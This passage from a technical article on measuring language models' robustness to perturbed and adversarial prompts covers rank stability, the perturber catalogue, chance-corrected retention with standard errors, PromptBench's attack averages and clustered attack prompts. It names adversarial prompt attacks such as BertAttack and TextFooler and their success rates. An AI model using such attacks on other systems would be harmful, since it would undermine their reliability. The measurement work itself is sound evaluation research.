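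The rankings were very similar, with Kendall's τ (the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse) above 0.9 on every benchmark. The scores were less stable. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original questions than on the middle half of the mixed versions. Across the benchmarks, the models on average gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions when the wording changed.

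Romanou and colleagues, by contrast, report that a single perturbation changes the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. They count a case if the order changes at all, so reversing one of the 15 pairs of models is enough. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, incorrectly describes this as a reversal between two models. That would be remarkable, since shuffling the models at random reverses any given pair only half the time.

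Their average scores show how much the two counts differ. The table compares the ranking on clean questions with the ranking under each family of changes, using accuracy averaged over the six benchmarks. "Padding" adds characters such as quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt.

| Change | Pairs reversed, no solved examples | Pairs reversed, with solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level changes | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
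| Padding | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Added context | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Paraphrases | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

The order of the models changes in five of the eight comparisons (63%), but only 7 of the 120 model pairs reverse (6%). The published 63% matches only by coincidence, since it covers individual benchmarks and perturbations. In every reversal, the two models' clean scores were within 1.6 points of each other. Two of the reversals involve a pair of Qwen models that scored 55.96% and 55.97% on clean questions.

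In these averages, a 6% reversal rate corresponds to a τ of about 0.88, close to the values that Lunardi and colleagues found. With 34 models there are 561 pairs, so a τ of 0.9 means that about 28 pairs are reversed. If Lunardi and colleagues had counted every change in the order, a single reversed pair would have been enough for them to report a changed ranking on a benchmark.

Some of the disagreement is real, because the studies tested different changes to the prompts. Lunardi and colleagues tested only paraphrases, while the rankings in *Brittlebench* changed most under padding. On single benchmarks without solved examples, padding with quotation marks or blank lines gave average rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.67. Among six models, one model dropping three places would give a correlation in this range. Spaces around punctuation and split words changed the rankings much less, with correlations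 of 0.87 to 0.91.

Rank stability also depends on which models are compared. Average accuracy in the study by Lunardi and colleagues ranged from 24% to 87%, and six models were at 24%, about the level of guessing. Paraphrasing is unlikely to move any of those six above the leaders, and pairs with such large gaps raise τ. The six models in *Brittlebench* were much closer together, between 47% and 58% without solved examples. High stability across a wide range of models is therefore weak evidence that the order of two models with similar scores is stable.

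### A shared catalogue of perturbations

Studies are easier to compare if they use the same perturbations. Two research teams may both report results for "typos" even though one swaps neighbouring keys and the other deletes letters. Tran, at IBM Research, released a software catalogue called perturber to address this. It defines 68 perturbations in 11 families, including spelling, lookalike characters, layout, padding and paraphrasing. One leaves the text unchanged and serves as a control.

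A tester gives the program a text, the name of one perturbation, its settings and a seed (a number that fixes the random choices). For most perturbations in the catalogue, the same request always produces the same text, but paraphrases and other changes that need a language model may vary. An optional extra lets testers reproduce ten perturbations from *Brittlebench* by running its code.

Testers can apply one perturbation after another, but they need to report the order. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then removing the space gives "HelloWorld", while removing the space first gives "Helloworld". Romanou and colleagues found that order affected model scores when they combined pairs of perturbations on MMLU, and some combinations lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B by up to about 45%.

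It is less certain that the catalogue's perturbations preserve meaning. Tran had a language model judge whether the original and altered texts in 313 pairs meant the same thing. It accepted every pair in the formatting and padding families but only 74% in the word-level family, which includes swapping "their" for "there". The average acceptance rate was 67% for perturbations classed as meaning-preserving in the catalogue and 15% for the others. Tran argues that some low scores reflect the design of the test, since the judge treated an added emotional phrase as a changed message. The pairs came from only six inputs, so the percentages are rough, and a person would still need to check any one perturbation before a study relied on it.

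Tran's paper evaluates the program rather than the robustness of models, but it gives an early result from a separate study. Swapping easily confused words left each model's average accuracy almost unchanged, although around fifty of each model's answers changed. Two studies could compare those changes question by question if they used this perturbation with the same seed, settings, questions, prompt and scoring rule.

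## Uncertainty, averages and rankings

Two studies that use the same perturbation, prompt and scoring rule can still report different scores, because each tests a limited sample of texts. Chance-corrected retention, R = (a − c)/(s0 − c), combines the sampling errors of two accuracies and can magnify them.

### The standard error of a corrected score

A standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of similar texts would give. For an accuracy s on n independent texts, it is √(s(1 − s)/n). A score of 90% on 1,000 texts has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points.

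To find the standard error of R, statisticians use the delta method, which treats R as a straight line over the small range in which the two accuracies are likely to vary. A small rise in a raises R by 1/(s0 − c) times as much, and a small rise in s0 lowers it by R/(s0 − c) times as much. This gives the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

Var(R) ≈ [Var(a) + R² Var(s0) − 2R Cov(a, s0)] / (s0 − c)².

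The covariance is there because both scores come from the same items. If the system gets a share b of the items right both before and after the attack, then

Cov(a, s0) = (b − a·s0)/n.

The covariance between clean and attacked scores is usually positive, because an item that is easy on clean text tends to stay easy under attack. A sample with many easy items raises both scores, which changes the normalised score R less than if only one of them rose. Ignoring the covariance therefore usually makes R look less certain than it is.

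| 1,000 items, c = 0.5 | R | Standard error, ignoring covariance | Standard error if the attack repairs no wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.55 to 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The classifier in the second row starts only five points above the floor, so small errors in either score have a large effect on R. Even with the covariance included, its R could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. If the attack corrects no wrong answers, however, the 3-point drop has a standard error of only 0.5. The experiment therefore shows clearly that the attack lowered the score, but not what share of the five-point margin it removed. The plain ratio is 0.95 with a standard error of 0.01, but this precision is misleading because a guesser's ratio would also be close to 1.

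A measured floor has its own sampling error, which adds (1 − R)² Var(c) and two more covariance terms to the numerator. In the scrambled-text test by Cao and colleagues, Llama-2-70b had an R of 0.34 on 346 questions. Ignoring all covariances, its standard error is about 0.08 if we treat the floor as exact and 0.10 if we include the floor's sampling error. Falcon-180b's R of 0.28 is less than one standard error away, so there is little reason to rank either model above the other on this test.

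### The paired bootstrap

A tester can also estimate the uncertainty by resampling, which needs no formula for the variance. From 1,000 items, a program draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. It calculates R from the clean and attacked results of the items drawn. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the R values form a 95% interval.

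Keeping each item's two results together preserves the covariance between them. If the tester made ten altered versions of every sentence, all ten have to stay with their original because they are not independent items. To compare two systems, the program uses the same draws for both and records the difference between their R values for each draw.

The resulting interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test items. A random attack might find different alterations on a second run, and a different instruction might change every answer. The tester has to rerun the attack or try other instructions to measure that variation.

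Neither method works well close to the floor. With a true clean score of 55%, a floor of 50% and 200 items, about 9% of samples have a clean score at or below the floor. In those samples R is undefined or has a negative denominator. The delta method's linear approximation also fails near the floor.

One workable rule is to withhold R unless the clean score is at least five standard errors above the floor. On a balanced two-label task, this requires a clean score of about 58% with 1,000 items and 67% with 200. The threshold of five is a judgement, and a stricter tester could choose ten. When R is withheld, readers still need the clean score, the attacked score and the floor.

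### When averaging changes the winner

Suppose two models take the same two tests, one with a floor of 0.5 and the other with a floor of 0.1.

| | Floor 0.5 | Floor 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.90 to 0.60 | 0.80 to 0.64 |
| Model Y | 0.90 to 0.75 | 0.80 to 0.50 |

X's plain ratios are 0.667 and 0.800, and Y's are 0.833 and 0.625. After correction, X's ratios are 0.25 and 0.77, and Y's are 0.63 and 0.57.

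A tester can either calculate a ratio for each task and average the ratios, or average the clean and attacked scores across tasks first and then calculate a single ratio.

| Summary | X | Y | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of plain ratios | 0.733 | 0.729 | X |
| Plain ratio of means | 0.729 | 0.735 | Y |
| Mean of corrected values | 0.51 | 0.60 | Y |
| Corrected ratio of means | 0.58 | 0.59 | Y |

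X ranks first only by the mean of plain ratios, and its lead there is 0.004. With 1,000 items per task, the standard error of the difference between the two models' means is about 0.02, ignoring covariances, so that lead is too small to distinguish from a tie. The gap of 0.09 between the mean corrected values is almost three times its standard error of 0.03. But these standard errors don't include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Each model did better on one task, so a third task could determine the order.

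The ratio of means is a weighted average of the separate ratios. For corrected values,

Σ(aᵢ − cᵢ)/Σ(s0ᵢ − cᵢ) = Σ wᵢRᵢ, with wᵢ = (s0ᵢ − cᵢ)/Σ(s0ⱼ − cⱼ).

The test with a floor of 0.5 gets 36% of the weight here, and the other test gets 64% because it has more room above its floor. The mean of ratios weights the two tests equally.

A study of how models fare on a typical task should use the mean of ratios, which treats tasks equally. This mean becomes unreliable if any task has a clean score near the floor. If the earlier example, where the score fell from 0.55 to 0.52, were added as a third task, it would get a third of the weight in the mean of ratios but only about 4% in the ratio of means. The tester can avoid this problem by not reporting R for that task, provided they leave the task out for every model compared.

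### PromptBench's averages

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced PDR in *PromptBench*, later renamed *PromptRobust*, and relied on averages of this kind. They attacked the instructions that tell a language model what to do. Later versions cover 13 datasets for tasks such as sentiment analysis, language inference, translation and mathematics. The team wrote ten prompts of each of four types (with or without solved examples, and with or without a role for the model to play) and attacked the three that worked best. All the models tested are now outdated.

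PromptBench's *Adversarial Prompt Leaderboard* gives the average PDR for each attack and its standard deviation, which describes how widely the separate results vary.

| Attack | Change to the prompt | Mean PDR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Typing errors | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| DeepWordBug | Typing errors | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| TextFooler | Replaced words | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| BertAttack | Replaced words | 0.33 | 0.34 |
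| CheckList | Random strings at the end | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| StressTest | Phrases such as "and true is true" at the end | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Semantic | Prompts translated from six other languages | 0.22 | 0.26 |

An early version of the paper puts the average loss from word-level attacks at 33%. A later version gives 39% in its introduction but 33% in its results section, and the table supports the lower figure. Some of the loss came from prompts that no longer made sense. One included the words "pause between 'positive' and 'negative' to describe its thoughtful". In one version, leaving out the prompts that human judges rejected lowered the average losses for the two word-level attacks from 33% and 35% to 29% and 31%.

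T5, a Google model, has a mean PDR of 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.19, and ChatGPT has a mean of 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.26. The two ranges overlap almost completely, but this doesn't rule out a ranking, because standard deviations measure the spread of the results and not the standard error of each mean. Both models were tested on the same 13 datasets, and T5 had the lower PDR on 11 of them. The average difference is 0.046 with a standard error of about 0.017, so T5 probably lost a smaller share of its score on tasks like these.

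The models' averages don't all cover the same datasets. Vicuna and Llama 2 have no results for reading comprehension, translation or mathematics, where Zhu and colleagues found their output meaningless. UL2, another Google model, ties with GPT-4 at 0.08 over all 13 datasets, but over the nine with results for every model, UL2 averages 0.05 and GPT-4 still averages 0.08. The team also tested GPT-4 with prompts developed by attacking ChatGPT, and they warn that its good result may only show that those prompts transfer poorly.

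### Clean scores below the floor

In the paper's table of clean scores, Vicuna is below the uniform floor on eight of its nine datasets. On the ninth, MRPC, it scored 50.15%, about what random guessing would give. The leaderboard presents it as the least robust model, with an average PDR of 0.69. Its low clean scores mean that it often failed to give a permitted answer even before any attack, so much of that PDR probably reflects changes in how often it gave one.

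Llama 2 is a more revealing case, because its clean scores were above the uniform floor on four datasets and below it on five. Its mean PDR was 0.31 on the four and 0.67 on the five. The published average of 0.51 therefore owes much to tasks on which the model was already doing worse than guessing. (These clean scores are averages over prompts, and the three best prompts that the team attacked may have started somewhat higher.)

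The table gives estimates of R for some of the results, calculated from the paper's clean scores and the leaderboard's PDRs. The estimates are approximate because an average of ratios does not exactly determine an average attacked score. All four tasks have a uniform floor of 50%. In QNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Model and dataset | Clean score | Mean PDR | Implied attacked score | R |
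|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2, SST-2 | 95.92% | 0.03 | 93.0% | 0.94 |
| T5, QNLI | 85.12% | 0.33 | 57.0% | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT, WNLI | 61.07% | 0.14 | 52.5% | Withheld |
| Llama 2, MRPC | 49.15% | 0.84 | 7.9% | Withheld |
| Vicuna, SST-2 | 21.12% | 0.83 | 3.6% | Withheld |

For Vicuna, the formula would give an R of 1.6, as if the attack had made the model more capable. ChatGPT had a low PDR of 0.14 on WNLI, but its clean score was only 11 points above the floor. With 71 examples, that is less than two standard errors, so the data can't show how much skill the model had to lose.

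T5, UL2 and ChatGPT started well above the uniform chance baseline on the other eight classification datasets. Correcting for that baseline raises UL2's average loss from 0.05 to 0.11, T5's from 0.13 to 0.32 and ChatGPT's from 0.17 to 0.43. The ranking stays the same, but the corrected losses for T5 and ChatGPT are roughly two and a half times their PDR values.

PDR also carries little information at the other extreme. When the team attacked both the prompt and the text, GPT-4 got none of the 148 AdvGLUE sentiment sentences right under BertAttack. Its PDR there is 1, but random guessing would get about 74 right. The altered instruction must have made the model reverse its labels or answer in some other form, so the zero doesn't show that it could no longer recognise sentiment.

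The search for adversarial prompts can also produce a positive PDR even when the model has no skill to lose. Zhu and colleagues evaluated the whole dataset about 100 times on average to find one adversarial prompt. If a model guessed at random on WNLI's 71 examples for every prompt, the worst of 100 independent prompts would score about 35%, a PDR of 0.30. This is only a rough guide, because the prompts tried in a real search aren't independent. Starting from the best three of ten prompts raises the PDR further, since some of them probably owed their high clean scores to luck.

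Small denominators also explain the strangest averages in the paper, because a few prompts with tiny clean scores can dominate a mean of PDRs, just as single examples can. Prompts that the team developed against T5 with BertAttack gave Vicuna a mean PDR of −1.39 with a standard deviation of 5.67. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar negative result for Vicuna as an unanticipated enhancement, but small denominators could also produce it.

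### Measuring against a trend

Another approach compares a model with what other models of similar clean accuracy achieve. Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers on ordinary photographs and on photographs from different sources. Classifiers that were more accurate on the first tended to be more accurate on the second, following a clear trend. The researchers fitted this trend, β, to the models that had no special robustness training. They define effective robustness as

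a − β(s0),

the score on the harder images minus the score that the trend predicts from the clean one. A positive value means that a model beats the trend.

A text benchmark could use the same measure for perturbed text if it tests enough models on the same stored texts. Suppose random typos leave a guesser at the floor c, and the reference models lie on a straight line through that point with slope k. The prediction is c + k(s0 − c), and effective robustness becomes

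a − c − k(s0 − c) = (s0 − c)(R − k).

In this case, effective robustness is the amount by which a model's corrected retention exceeds the reference models' usual retention, multiplied by s0 − c, the model's clean score above the floor. It stays stable near the floor because it doesn't divide by s0 − c.

Effective robustness depends on the reference models. Suppose a two-label classifier's score falls from 90% to 75%. If the reference models typically keep half of their score above the 50% floor, the trend predicts 70% and the classifier's effective robustness is +5 points. If a newer set of reference models keeps three-quarters, the trend predicts 80% and the same classifier gets −5 points. Taori and colleagues caution that the trend may differ for other kinds of change and may depend on more than clean accuracy, such as a model's architecture.

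Effective robustness can be misleading when the trend line is fitted to too few models, as PromptBench's SST-2 results show. Excluding Vicuna and GPT-4 leaves four models, with clean scores between 90% and 96%. A straight line fitted to their clean and implied attacked scores gives Llama 2 an effective robustness of about +1 point and UL2 about −1, even though Llama 2 lost the most of the four and UL2 the least. The line is so steep that it predicts an attacked score of 43%, worse than guessing, for a model with a clean score of 85%. The 34 models in the study by Lunardi and colleagues would give a much more reliable trend for paraphrases.

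A defence can also achieve positive effective robustness by lowering clean accuracy. Suppose an undefended model scores 90% on clean data and 70% under attack, exactly as the trend predicts. A defence lowers its clean score to 70% and its attacked score to 64%. The trend predicts an attacked score of 60% at that clean score, so effective robustness is +4 points, although the attacked score fell by 6 points. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in the attacked score that a defence produces, and require a useful defence to be positive on both measures. Few of their models met that standard, and none had large values on both.

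### Prompts that resemble one another

Standard errors are too small if they treat similar prompts as independent evidence. Each attack in PromptBench produced 684 results from the five models that the team attacked directly, with 12 prompts for each of 57 pairs of model and dataset. (The paper's arithmetic for the total number of attacked prompts contains a stray factor of 2 or 3, but its stated total, 4,788, fits these figures.)

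If N results come in groups of m, and results in the same group have correlation ρ, the standard error of their mean is the standard deviation multiplied by

√([1 + (m − 1)ρ]/N).

BertAttack's results have a standard deviation of 0.34, so the standard error of their mean is 0.013 if the 12 results in each group are independent. If the 12 are identical, there are effectively 57 results instead of 684, and the standard error is 0.045. Even 0.045 may be too small, because the 57 groups share only five models.

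In PromptBench the groups are known in advance, but other collections of attack prompts may contain many unlabelled variations on one idea. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), propose a Bayesian hierarchical model to deal with this, and apply it to adversarial robustness benchmarks, whose prompts often cluster around known weaknesses. Their method turns each prompt into an embedding, groups prompts with similar meanings and pools the results within each group. The model learns the number of groups from the embeddings. Part of the grouping is deterministic, which helps prevent overfitting.

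Hierarchical models combine evidence across groups. Suppose an attack succeeds on 30% of all prompts but on four of the five prompts in one group. The group's own rate, 80%, comes from very little data. If the model gives the overall rate the weight of ten extra prompts, the estimate for the group becomes (4 + 3)/(5 + 10), or 47%. The same weighting would barely change the estimate for a group with 500 prompts.

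Llewellyn and Gray report that their method reduced mean absolute error by 4% to 73%, so the benefit depends heavily on the benchmark. The method also relies on the embeddings capturing more than meaning, since two prompts with similar meanings may exploit different weaknesses, and a typo can change a system's answer without changing the meaning.

Statistics also can't settle whether grouped prompts should count individually or as one attack. Suppose a benchmark contains 80 versions of one attack, all successful, and 20 unrelated attacks that all fail. The success rate is 80% if every prompt counts equally, but about 5% if every kind of attack does. The 80% figure suits a tester who expects attackers to use those prompts in those proportions, while the 5% figure suits one who wants to know how many kinds of weakness a system has.

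### The numbers to publish

Most of the measures in this section can be calculated from four counts for each task: the items that the system answered correctly both with and without the attack, those it answered correctly only without the attack, those it answered correctly only under attack, and those it answered wrongly both times. Suppose the counts are 690, 210, 10 and 90. The clean score is then 90%, the attacked score 70%, the PDR 22% and the ASR 23%. With a floor of 50%, R is 0.50 and its standard error, including the covariance, is 0.03.

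The table lists the minimum that a study of classification or multiple-choice tasks should publish.

| Published for each system and task | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The four counts above | Calculate the clean and attacked scores, PDR, ASR, R and their standard errors |
| How often each label is correct among the scored items, and any measured floor | Calculate the uniform and majority floors or choose another |
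| Unreadable replies on clean and attacked text, and the rule for scoring them | Separate format failures from wrong answers |
| The type of attack, its rate or size limit, and the number of tries or queries | Calculate the right guessing baseline and match other studies |
| The number of prompts tried and the rule for choosing among them | Allow for lucky or unlucky prompts |
| Human judgements on a sample of successful attacks | Estimate how many changed the correct label |
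| An interval for each R, the averaging formula and any tasks left out | Check whether a ranking depends on noise or on the average |

For chrF and other measures that score each text on a scale, the clean and attacked scores for every item replace the four counts. AUROC requires each text's label and the classifier's raw output for that text. Readers also need a file of item-level results to run a paired bootstrap between two systems, because the four counts don't show whether both systems failed on the same items.
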